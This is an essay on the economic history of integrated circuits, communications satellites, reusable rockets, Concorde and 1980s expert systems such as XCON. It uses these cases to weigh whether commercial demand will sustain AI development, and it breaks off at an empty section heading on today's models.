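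The first commercial product to use a chip was a Zenith hearing aid in 1964. Hearing aids, like missiles, have to be small and light, and buyers would pay extra for that. Computer makers followed on a much larger scale. The Burroughs Corporation planned to buy 20 million chips for one series of office computers, 25 times as many as the second generation of Apollo computers needed. By then the leading chip makers were short of capacity and less interested in meeting Apollo's strict requirements, so Ford-owned Philco made most of the chips for the computers that flew to the Moon.

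The end of the Moon flights had no visible effect on the chip industry. American chip sales rose from $413 million in 1969 to $1.2 billion in 1974 and $2.1 billion in 1978, when the government bought only a tenth of the total. Makers of electronic calculators, not the armed forces, prompted the development of the microprocessor, which put a computer's main processor on a single chip. In 1980 the Pentagon started a program to get faster chips suited to its weapons, but the government, the industry's original anchor customer, had become too small a buyer to steer the market. The Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten, and Mowery judges that the program failed to meet its objectives.

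### Communications satellites

Satellites found customers even more easily, because telephone companies were already selling calls across the ocean. The telephone company AT&T paid for Telstar, which relayed live television between the United States and Europe in July 1962. That year Congress created a private company, Comsat, to develop the business, and an international consortium, Intelsat, followed in 1964. Intelsat's first satellite, nicknamed Early Bird, began commercial service across the Atlantic in June 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel.

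NASA also bought satellite links for Apollo. It needed dependable connections to its tracking stations and ships, and its business helped justify Intelsat's second series of satellites, which went into orbit from 1966 on. But Intelsat did not depend on Apollo for long. An Intelsat satellite from 1971 could carry about 4,000 calls, and one from 1989 could carry about 24,000. In 1975 the cable channel HBO began sending programs to local cable companies by satellite, which gave satellite operators a new and lasting group of customers. Most of this growth came after the last Apollo flight in 1972, while no astronaut traveled beyond low Earth orbit.

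Satellites also lost customers. In 1988 the first fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic opened with room for about 40,000 calls, and undersea cables went on to take most long-distance telephone traffic. The satellite business kept growing because satellites were better suited to television. A satellite can send the same signal to millions of dishes at once, whereas a cable has to reach every house.

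A technology can survive even when the business that built it fails to recover its investment, as happened with the satellite telephone company Iridium. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites and opened for service in November 1998. Its handsets were bulky, its calls were expensive, and ordinary mobile phones had spread much faster than its planners expected. It filed for bankruptcy after nine months. New owners bought the network for about $25 million, with the Pentagon as anchor customer. The network has operated ever since because revenue from its customers could cover the running costs, though it could never have repaid the original investors.

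### NASA's cargo orders and reusable rockets

Commercial satellites needed rockets, but for decades their owners bought too few launches to change the rocket business. The change began with an order from NASA, which needed a company to carry supplies to the International Space Station after the space shuttle retired. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX for reaching milestones in developing a rocket and a cargo capsule. In December 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from a competitor, Orbital Sciences, for $1.9 billion. SpaceX had reached orbit for the first time three months earlier, after three failures, and had almost run out of money.

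Haigh describes the policy change behind these orders. NASA had traditionally paid companies to develop equipment to its specifications, but now it bought the use of rockets that companies had developed themselves. He dates the change to the Obama administration, although NASA signed the first cargo contracts under George W. Bush. NASA still paid part of the development costs, so SpaceX's early prices did not reflect commercial demand alone.

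Launch prices fell a long way. A shuttle flight cost very roughly $1.5 billion and could carry about 27,500 kilograms to low orbit, which works out to around $55,000 per kilogram. In 2016, SpaceX advertised its Falcon 9 at $62 million with a maximum load of 22,800 kilograms, which works out to about $2,700 per kilogram. This comparison overstates the drop, because the shuttle also carried a crew, some uncrewed rockets of its time were much cheaper, and the Falcon 9 can lift its maximum load only if SpaceX throws the whole rocket away.

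Reuse did not lower the advertised price of a Falcon 9 launch. SpaceX first landed a booster, the rocket's large lower stage, in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017. The list price rose from about $54 million in 2012 to close to $70 million by 2024. Inflation explains part of the rise, but SpaceX also had little competition and could keep most of what it saved. In 2020, Elon Musk put the extra cost of flying a used Falcon 9 at about $15 million, while other companies were still paying the list price to launch their satellites.

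SpaceX was the customer that gained the most from cheap launches. In 2019 it began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers to sell internet access, mainly in places that cables serve badly. By the end of 2025 Starlink had more than nine million customers. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets that year, and roughly three-quarters of them carried Starlink satellites. Musk said in June 2025 that he expected about $15.5 billion in revenue for the year, including about $1.1 billion from NASA. Starlink had become the company's largest business, and households, ships and airlines now pay for much of the world's launch activity through their monthly bills.

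### Why did it take forty years?

Private demand for satellites appeared in 1965, but customers would not have bought many more launches if the price had fallen. A satellite 36,000 kilometers above the equator can serve about a third of the Earth's surface and last more than a decade, so the world needed only a couple of dozen new commercial ones in a typical year. The satellite also often cost more than its launch. If the launch accounted for a third of a project's cost, halving the launch price would cut the total by only a sixth. Manufacturers therefore built few rockets, learned slowly and kept charging high prices, so the rocket industry saw little of the cycle of growing sales and falling prices that chips had.

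Government policy made it harder for new rocket companies to start. The United States launched commercial satellites on the shuttle for less than the full cost until the Challenger disaster ended the practice in 1986. Private rocket companies had to compete with the subsidized shuttle and, after 1986, with missile makers that had been filling military orders for decades.

Internet access supplied the missing demand for launches, because a network in low orbit needs thousands of satellites and has to replace them every few years. Teledesic, backed by Bill Gates, tried to build one in the 1990s and gave up in 2002 without offering any service. Launches and satellites were still too expensive, and far fewer people wanted fast internet than do now. Haigh adds that SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin, founded by Jeff Bezos, relied on better computer hardware and software to steer their rockets back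 to the ground, and that the same progress shrank the satellites. Cheap rockets therefore depended partly on cheap chips, and also on founders with fortunes from internet companies who would accept years of losses.

These causes are hard to separate because they all changed at about the same time. The most important seems to be the lack of a market that grew quickly when prices fell, because it also explains why established rocket makers did not try to make their rockets reusable, even though they had money and engineers.

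### Physics and the size of the purchase

It would be too simple to conclude that chips grew and Moon flights stopped because chips had customers. Chips also had far more room to improve. Engineers could make transistors smaller, and for decades smaller ones were faster, cheaper and less power-hungry at the same time. Rockets face a stricter limit, which the rocket equation describes:

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁).

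Here Δ*v* is the change in speed a rocket needs, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometers per second, typical of kerosene engines, a single-stage rocket would have to be about 93 percent fuel and oxidizer at liftoff. Hydrogen engines, which the Saturn V's upper stages already used in the 1960s, reach about 4.5 kilometers per second and lower the figure to 88 percent. SpaceX cut costs by making rockets more cheaply and recovering the booster. The savings were large, but nobody can repeat them every two years as chip makers did with smaller transistors.

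The size of a single purchase matters just as much. Hall could spend $4,350 on a hundred chips to find out whether they worked, but a customer can't buy a small part of a Moon landing as a trial. Manufacturers also get more practice with cheap units because they make more of them. Apollo's two generations of computers used about a million chips, which is nearly 20 doublings of total production, while NASA launched only 13 Saturn V rockets, fewer than four doublings. If both had become 25 percent cheaper with each doubling, the last chip would have cost 0.3 percent as much as the first, and the last rocket about 35 percent as much. Even with eager private customers, Moon flight would have become cheaper far more slowly than computing.

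Chatbot answers are cheap, and companies can sell them by the billion, but a new frontier model is a single large expense that comes before any sale. The history of chips is therefore a better guide to how cheaply people will be able to use AI than to whether each new model will pay for itself.

Customers also decide which part of a technology grows. Cheaper launches let companies sell satellite internet to millions of subscribers and trips to Earth orbit to a small number of private passengers, but they have not produced a market for trips to the Moon. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa booked a SpaceX flight around the Moon in 2018 and canceled it in 2024, after long delays to the rocket.

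### Haigh's case against corporate "moonshots"

Haigh objects to the way technology companies use the word "moonshot." He criticizes Astro Teller, the Captain of Moonshots at X, a research division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Teller advises teams to build cheap prototypes, look for reasons a project will fail, and abandon it early. X followed this advice when it dropped a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million. Haigh points out that NASA did the opposite. It accepted a fixed goal and deadline, and when two methods would both work it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. He writes that Apollo was about "doing something absurdly expensive and difficult once," with a few repeats, and had no direct economic return.

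Haigh, who writes that "nothing economically viable or practical deserves to be called a moonshot," contrasts Apollo with ARPANET, the government computer network that grew into the internet. ARPANET's first four sites connected in 1969, a few months after the first Moon landing, and it had about 30 by 1972. It had received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding by the time Apollo officially ended. But people found it useful immediately, especially for email, and its builders kept changing it to suit its users. About half the world's population was using the internet when Haigh wrote.

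Haigh also sees limits to what companies can do. He notes that in 11 years nobody won the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which offered $30 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon. He thought companies had become too timid, though he was writing before the boom in AI spending. In his view, anyone who wants something as astonishing as a Moon landing will have to pay for it without expecting a profit.

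His distinction is useful, because a company that calls its project a moonshot is comparing a product it hopes to sell for years with a program that ended soon after it succeeded. But chips don't fit neatly on either side of it. Apollo and Minuteman placed large orders at high prices when almost nobody else would buy, because their fixed goals required chips before prices fell. Burroughs and Zenith bought chips later, when they were better and cost less. A project with an end point can start an industry that outlasts it if other people want what its suppliers have learned to make.

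## Concorde: a product with customers that was still withdrawn

Concorde, a British-French airliner, carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. British Airways and Air France sold tickets on it from 1976 to 2003. More than 2.5 million people flew on British Airways' aircraft alone, according to the airline's *Concorde announcement* (2003). Concorde had paying customers, which the Moon flights never did. Yet both airlines withdrew it without a replacement, and no airline has sold tickets for supersonic flights since.

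### A treaty without an exit

Britain and France signed a treaty on November 29, 1962, to build Concorde. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) describes the British Cabinet papers from that month. R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that the aircraft might "enhance British and French prestige" but that American industry might later replace it with something better. The committee he chaired thought the proposal could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, would invest their own money. The Cabinet approved the project anyway.

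The treaty had no point at which Britain or France could stop. A new British government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964 and gave up within three months. According to *Love that Bird* in the London Review of Books, lawyers told British ministers for almost twenty years that leaving would cost more in damages to France than continuing. Britain therefore could not easily stop paying for Concorde, whereas Congress could cut Apollo's budget every year.

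The two governments first expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. The estimate rose to £275 million in 1964 and £1,065 million at the end of 1973, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament. Hansard (1981) gives the final figure as £1,126 million, about seven times the first estimate. Inflation explains much of the rise. At 1962 prices, the 1973 estimate was £575 million, about three and a half times the original.

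Redesigns explain much of the rest. One civil servant recalled that when the aircraft became heavier, it needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. Engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased drag. The aircraft then needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry it, and larger wheels again. In the finished aircraft, fuel made up half the takeoff weight, and passengers and their luggage only about 6 percent.

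### Why the airlines dropped out

Sixteen airlines had taken 74 "options" on Concorde by 1967. Owen explains that these only reserved places in the delivery queue, and George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders." Airlines took them mainly because their competitors had.

Pan American, the leading American international airline, gave up its reservations for seven Concordes in January 1973, and most other airlines followed. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* explains the airline's reasoning. Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It cost $46 million with spare parts and had at most 128 seats, or about $359,000 a seat. A 747 cost $25 million and had 375 seats, or about $67,000 a seat. Pan American thought it might have to charge 20 percent more than first class, which cost $888 for a round trip between New York and Paris.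 Passengers would have paid about $178 extra to save six hours, or roughly $30 an hour. The airline's planners doubted that many people would pay that, and most of its passengers did not fly first class.

Only nine of the 74 options became firm orders, five from British Airways and four from Air France (Hansard, 1976). The British and French governments owned these airlines. The manufacturers needed at least 150 sales to break even. They built 20 aircraft, including four for testing and development, and 14 entered service, according to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*. The governments gave the unsold aircraft to the two airlines.

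Noise also limited where Concorde could fly. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people along its path hear as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the operator of New York's Kennedy Airport kept Concorde out until late 1977 because of its engine noise. Concorde's range barely covered Paris to New York, so these restrictions left it with few routes.

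Noise rules alone do not explain the failure, though. The route between London and New York was Concorde's best chance to pay for itself, because it lies almost entirely over the ocean and has more wealthy travelers than almost any other.

### Operating profit and full cost

British Airways calculated Concorde's operating profit by subtracting the costs of fuel, crew, airport charges and maintenance from ticket sales. The full cost also included developing Concorde, buying the aircraft, and keeping factories ready to make parts for such a small fleet. The table shows who covered each cost in Britain before 1984.

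| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | £3 million to £14 million a year less than ticket sales (1979 forecast) | Passengers |
| Buying aircraft and spares | About £16 million a year | Government, after 1979 |
| Manufacturers' losses on parts and support | £11 million in 1980, and an estimated £27 million in 1981 | Government |
| Britain's share of development | £574 million in total | Government |

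British Airways lost £30.5 million on Concorde in roughly its first three years, according to Hansard (1980). In 1979 the government canceled £160 million of the airline's capital, enough to write off its Concordes and their spares, and in return took 80 percent of any future surplus, according to Hansard (1979). Hansard also records that a minister then told Parliament the airline would need another £65 million to cover the aircraft and spares if Concorde's surplus over five years was £15 million, or £10 million if the surplus was £70 million. Both forecasts imply a cost of £80 million over five years, which even the larger surplus would not cover.

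Concorde's ticket sales did not cover the cost of flying it until John King became chairman of British Airways in 1981 and the airline began to sell it as a luxury. The airline asked first-class passengers on ordinary flights to guess the Concorde fare. All the guesses were well above the real fare, so British Airways raised it to the average guess. It dropped most Concorde routes except those across the Atlantic and added charter flights for enthusiasts. Because it no longer had to recover the purchase price, it could leave aircraft in the hangar when it could not fill them. It soon expected an operating profit of about £10 million a year.

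The government then asked British Airways to pay for the manufacturers' support as well, and the forecast fell to about £23 million over five years, even after the manufacturers had cut their costs. The airline accepted and paid the government £16.5 million for the stock of spares, for release from the profit share and toward one year's support, according to Hansard (1984). None of Concorde's ticket revenue had gone directly toward its development costs, according to Hansard (1986). The French government was still paying 90 percent of Air France's operating losses on Concorde in 1983, according to Australian Aviation's *Yesteryear* (1993).

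### Why nobody built a successor

A manufacturer considering a successor in 1984 could have worked out what an airline would pay for one. A profit of £23 million over five years from seven aircraft is about £0.66 million per aircraft per year, or roughly £16 million per aircraft over 25 years. But British companies alone had spent £368 million on producing and initially supporting 16 Concordes, or £23 million per aircraft for about half the work. An airline that paid what the aircraft cost to build would have lost money even if taxpayers had again covered all development costs.

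British Airways may well have beaten its forecast in the boom years that followed. If its profit had been three times the forecast, each aircraft would have earned about £49 million, enough to cover construction but with almost nothing left for interest or development. This comparison also overstates how much of the construction cost Concorde would have recovered, because that cost is in 1970s pounds, which were worth more.

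Selling 150 Concordes would have reduced the development cost to only £7.5 million per aircraft. But British Airways made money by selling a small number of seats at very high fares, and airlines flying 150 Concordes would have had to fill about ten times as many seats. They could have done that only by cutting fares, while each passenger still needed as much fuel. Chip makers could cut their prices because their costs fell as sales grew, but Concorde's largest running costs would hardly have fallen.

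### The 2003 retirement

An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks had reduced air travel. On April 10, 2003, Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire the aircraft that year.

Concorde still had passengers, but fewer than before, and it was becoming more expensive to maintain. Air France's Concorde flights had been about half full before the Iraq war began that March and were about 20 percent full afterward. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the aircraft, expected maintenance over the next few years to cost £40 million more than the airlines had planned. A new security door for the cockpit cost $300,000, against as little as $25,000 on a Boeing, because so few Concordes needed one.

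*BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde* (Webster, 2003) reports that British Airways' chairman, Lord Marshall, said his airline would have kept flying Concorde if the French had shared the extra maintenance costs. His complaint fits the commercial explanation. The two airlines shared the fixed cost of keeping Concorde in service, and once Air France wanted to leave, British Airways would have had to pay nearly all of it. Concorde was withdrawn because the customers who remained could not support the suppliers it needed.

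### Air travel after speed stopped improving

The speed of ordinary air travel has meanwhile plateaued. The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958, cruised at a little over 80 percent of the speed of sound, and a Boeing 787 today cruises at about 85 percent.

Almost everything else about flying improved. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and now carry nearly 5 billion a year, so every five hours they carry as many people as British Airways' Concordes did in 27 years. About one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings around 1970, compared with about one for every 14 million around 2020. New jets in 2019 burned about 40 percent less fuel than new jets in 1970 to carry the same load the same distance, and airlines also filled far more of their seats. The average US fare, adjusted for inflation, has roughly halved since the late 1970s.

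Physics is part of the reason. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and at its cruising speed Concorde produced less than half as much lift for each unit of drag as a 747. Concorde had shown that engineers could overcome the problem, but the solution was expensive. In 2001 Boeing proposed a more modest increase in speed with the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown 15 to 20 percent faster than other airliners without breaking the sound barrier. Airlines preferred lower running costs, so Boeing dropped it in 2002 and used much of the same technology in the 787, which flies at an ordinary speed on about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

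According to the London Review of Books, Concorde failed because its planners assumed in 1962 that flying would remain a pastime of the very rich, who would want to go faster, whereas Boeing built the 747 for the mass market. A reader, Hugh Turner, objected that flying had already spread well beyond the rich by then. The Cabinet papers support him, because they forecast a market for more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, far more than the very rich could have filled. The planners seem to have expected a large market and to have been wrong about what customers would pay for.

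Demand therefore decides which qualities of a product improve, as well as whether the product survives. Judged by speed alone, aviation stalled around 1960, just before its greatest growth. The hardest problem an AI model can solve is in some ways like an airliner's top speed. It attracts the most attention but may not be what most customers want to pay for. If they would rather have cheaper answers and fewer mistakes in routine work, developers will earn more by improving those. AI could then become far more useful while its most advanced abilities hardly changed.

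### Supersonic airliners in 2026

The American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound. Boom's small test jet, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound several times, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Kardoudi reported in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) that Boom first ran its engine core in November 2026.

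In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the American ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). A White House order requires the agency to finish the standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). NASA is testing an aircraft that makes a quiet "sonic thump" instead of a boom (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

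Boom had aimed to have Overture ready by 2029, but Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of its first customers, said in October 2026 that it would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom plans to use Overture's engine core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that will power AI data centers, and to sell the turbine before it finishes the airliner. AI companies could become the anchor customer for a supersonic engine. Their demand could also lead Boom to give up aircraft altogether if turbines prove to be the better business.

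### Is AI worth more than a few saved hours?

The comparison with Concorde may understate AI's commercial prospects. Concorde's only advantage over other airliners was speed, which helped only people crossing an ocean in a hurry. A more capable AI model could help with programming, medicine, law and engineering, and could do work that earlier models could not. Greater capability can also make routine work cheaper and more reliable, whereas Concorde's speed made every seat more expensive.

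The best evidence for this would be customers in many industries who kept paying more for the newest model even though an older, cheaper one still did their old tasks well. The extra revenue would also have to cover the cost of developing the new model after developers stopped using investors' money to hold prices down. If most customers instead switched to cheaper models as soon as those were good enough, they would be making the same kind of choice as the airlines that bought 747s.

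Trial projects and announced plans to buy would be much weaker evidence. Many of the world's largest airlines took options on Concorde, but the only two that bought it were owned by the governments that had paid to develop it.

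## Expert systems: the commercial AI boom of the 1980s and its collapse

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human experts to a narrow task, such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order. Companies built thousands of them in the 1980s, and a few saved their owners millions of dollars a year. The industry shrank anyway, and so did funding for AI research. The web post's claim that another AI winter is mathematically impossible depends on the assumption that earlier waves of AI had only hypothetical revenue. That assumption is wrong about the 1980s, which are the closest historical counterexample to the argument that commercial demand will keep AI from stalling.

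### How an expert system works

An expert system consists of a set of if-then rules and a separate program, the inference engine, that applies them. The engine keeps a list of facts about the case. It finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, carries out the rule's instruction, updates the list, and repeats until no rule matches.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but forgets the controller that the drive needs, and the computer's cabinet has no free slots. An invented system has three rules:

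1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

At first only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds a controller. The list now includes a controller without a slot, which matches rule 3, so the engine adds a cabinet. The cabinet has free slots, which matches rule 2, so the engine puts the controller in one. No rule matches now, and the order is complete. The facts of the order determined the sequence 1, 3, 2, which the programmer never specified. An order with a free slot would have needed only rules 1 and 2.

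This design makes it easy to add knowledge. If the company introduces a fast drive that needs a special controller, a programmer can add a fourth rule for fast drives and leave rule 1 alone, because many engines choose the more specific of two matching rules. But until that rule exists, the system will add the ordinary controller to every fast drive without any warning.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

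The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. DEC let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, and a typical system used about 90 of them. Before XCON, employees checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where each part went. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed.

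John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try rules instead. His prototype took about three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that he guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed, when it actually had a third. Special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
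| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version delivered for testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | About 6,000 | More products and options |

In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put it into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Some reports came from misunderstandings or typing errors, but about three-fifths concerned real faults in the rules or component data, so the program was probably wrong on nearly a quarter of orders.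 The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for.

DEC set up a group of 12 people to run and extend the system. Programmers needed about three months to become proficient in its rule language. Polit, a DEC engineer, says in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

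DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, gives XCON's savings as $25 million. Even the lower figure would have covered the upkeep, which would have been about $9 million a year if each of the 59 staff cost DEC $150,000 annually, a high estimate for the time.

But DEC could spread that cost over many orders. The number of rules depended on how many products DEC offered and how often they changed, and hardly at all on how many computers it sold. A manufacturer with an equally complicated catalog and a tenth of DEC's sales might have saved $2.5 million a year and paid nearly the same $9 million for upkeep. So although XCON was good evidence that an expert system could pay for itself, it gave most companies little reason to build one.

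### The size of the industry

Many companies tried expert systems. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system firm, recalled that new ones seemed to appear at a rate of one a week. The AI researcher Ted Senator writes in *Implications for AI Research* (2026) that estimates of investment in the field for 1985 are typically around $1 billion. Time reported that IBM had 50 systems running. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems in use, and several thousand small ones, in its trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990). Manufacturers accounted for about a third of the use, and the armed forces and other government agencies for about a quarter.

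Companies that sold software tools for building expert systems earned much less than this activity suggests. The newsletter estimated their American income, including consulting, at $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989. It said all its figures were inexact, and a rival report's were about twice as high. Even $200 million a year would have been small compared with the investment the industry had attracted.

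Customers could also keep most of the benefit by building systems themselves. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that an in-house pricing system was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the man had misspoken, though others took him seriously. Meanwhile Teknowledge, a leading vendor, was demonstrating its product with a wine-choosing program of about 40 rules. Collecting the knowledge was the most expensive part of an expert system, and vendors that sold a "shell," an inference engine without rules, left that part to the customer.

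### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, which ran poorly on many ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold similar machines. Research laboratories bought most of these workstations, in small numbers.

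The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo Computer had become good enough to run Lisp, and they cost far less. Engineers and scientists also bought workstations for many other purposes, so their makers could spread the cost of each new design over many more sales. Lisp machine makers had to pay for the design of special processors out of sales in a small market, then pay for new designs when ordinary chips caught up. The same cycle of growing sales and falling prices that had helped the chip industry in the 1960s now worked against them.

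Customers were also moving away from Lisp. At a meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brian McCune, a founder of Advanced Decision Systems, recalled that no client wanted a finished product in Lisp, because clients did not know how they would maintain it. His company rewrote its document-search program in C, a more common language, and it ran much faster.

Some of the demand moved to cheaper machines. Sun said about 5 percent of its revenue came from the AI market. Vendors of expert-system tools for mainframes, the large computers that companies already used for their records, increased their income from $11 million in 1988 to $22 million in 1989. Total income from tools and consulting rose by 19 percent that year, two years after the Lisp machine crash. In early 1990, the newsletter said that "the AI winter is over."

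It was wrong about the decade ahead, but its figures suggest that the crash of 1987 hit one kind of computer while many customers were still buying expert systems. The wider market weakened later. McCune's company sold for around $10 million in 1991, and he thought it would have sold for $20 million in 1989. Two leading sellers of mainframe tools, Aion and AI Corp, eventually merged. The four best-known specialists, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, survived into the late 1990s, but none exists today.

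### Why customers stopped buying

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable when a case fell outside their rules. A human expert who sees an unfamiliar disk drive can look it up or ask a colleague. An expert system had no general knowledge to fall back on and could not learn from its mistakes. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down enough everyday knowledge to solve this problem. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, about 5,000 times as many as XCON had, but never became the general reasoner Lenat wanted.

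Programmers could reduce brittleness by adding rules, but they also had to keep every rule correct. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, according to Wright (1993). If XCON's rules changed at the same rate, DEC had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or about ten every working day.

Rules can also interfere with one another. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. As the system grew 24-fold, from the 250-rule prototype to 6,000 rules, the number of pairs grew nearly 580-fold, from about 31,000 to about 18 million. These figures are an upper limit on the number of interacting pairs, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which kept most pairs from ever interacting. They still help to explain why XCON became harder to change as it grew. The 1980 rewrite removed a third of the rules even though it added new abilities,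 which surprised McDermott. DEC later designed a new rule language to make the system easier to maintain.

Few tasks suited the method. McDermott and DEC had almost begun with the PDP-11, an older line of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. By luck they chose a task hard enough to be worth automating and regular enough for rules. During the boom, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned of unrealistic expectations and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable tasks.

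A system could also succeed at its task without saving much work. Medical diagnosis attracted much research, but Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. At an airline, several agents may handle one reservation over several days, so the company needs a shared database more than an expert system. Other companies found that they had to hire AI specialists, who were then scarce and well paid, to maintain a program meant to automate expertise.

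Like expert systems, relational databases, which store records in linked tables, began as a disputed idea, came out of university and industrial laboratories in the same period, and reached the market through startups such as Oracle. They thrived because nearly every company keeps records of customers, stock and payments, and the same database software works for all of them. An expert system needed new rules for each task and often for each customer, so a sale to one company did little to lower the cost of serving the next. That difference probably limited the expert systems business more than any other.

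Phillips (1999) puts more blame on the companies in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based partly on industry interviews. Many founders were academics with little business experience and confused selling products with consulting. They also let the press and customers expect too much. Better managers might have saved some firms, but they could not have stopped DEC's products from changing or made diagnosis a larger part of medicine.

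### The government programs

Governments had also helped inflate the boom. In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation Project, a joint effort with industry and universities to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped invent expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future." He had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that stood to gain from such a program.

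In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised Congress military uses, including a self-driving vehicle, and assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects had disappointing results. DARPA gave up its main effort to build the vehicle at the end of 1987 and then moved money from AI to high-performance computing, partly under pressure from federal budget cuts. Japan's project also missed some of its goals, and the feared Japanese lead never appeared.

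Drew McDermott, a Yale professor (not the McDermott who designed XCON), had described much of this in 1984. In his worst case, the Pentagon's program and Japan's project would fail, every startup would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. Some people already called this scenario the "AI winter." The startups did better than he feared, but the rest of the scenario largely came true.

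The government cuts probably did not start the commercial decline, because sellers of Lisp machines were in trouble before DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle. The cuts hurt research more, because companies that bought expert systems wanted help with orders and equipment repairs, and few had any reason to pay for basic work on vision or learning. The public programs had also been partly a race against Japan, so some of their funding, like Apollo's, depended on a rivalry that could fade.

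### What was lost?

Companies still knew how to write rules. Oracle and other database makers added rule-based processing to their products, and cheaper expert-system shells ran on personal computers. Advanced Decision Systems' search program became the basis of a separate company, Verity, which went public in 1995 and later became part of Hewlett-Packard. People stopped calling many of these products AI once they became ordinary software.

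The method reached a plateau because adding more rules did not turn narrow systems into general ones. Meanwhile, investors and governments withdrew much of their money during the AI winter. By 2010, references to AI in a large collection of English-language books were less than a third as common as at their peak, though this is only a rough guide to funding and doesn't measure what the software could do. But American computer science departments made AI a core subject around 1990, in the middle of the winter, and funding for AI research was rising in South Korea.

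Companies that dismissed their AI groups could still lose individual working systems, even if they kept the code. Polit warned that an expert system quickly becomes obsolete if nobody updates it. If half of XCON's product knowledge changed at random each year, only an eighth of it would still have been correct after three years without maintenance.

### How today's models compare

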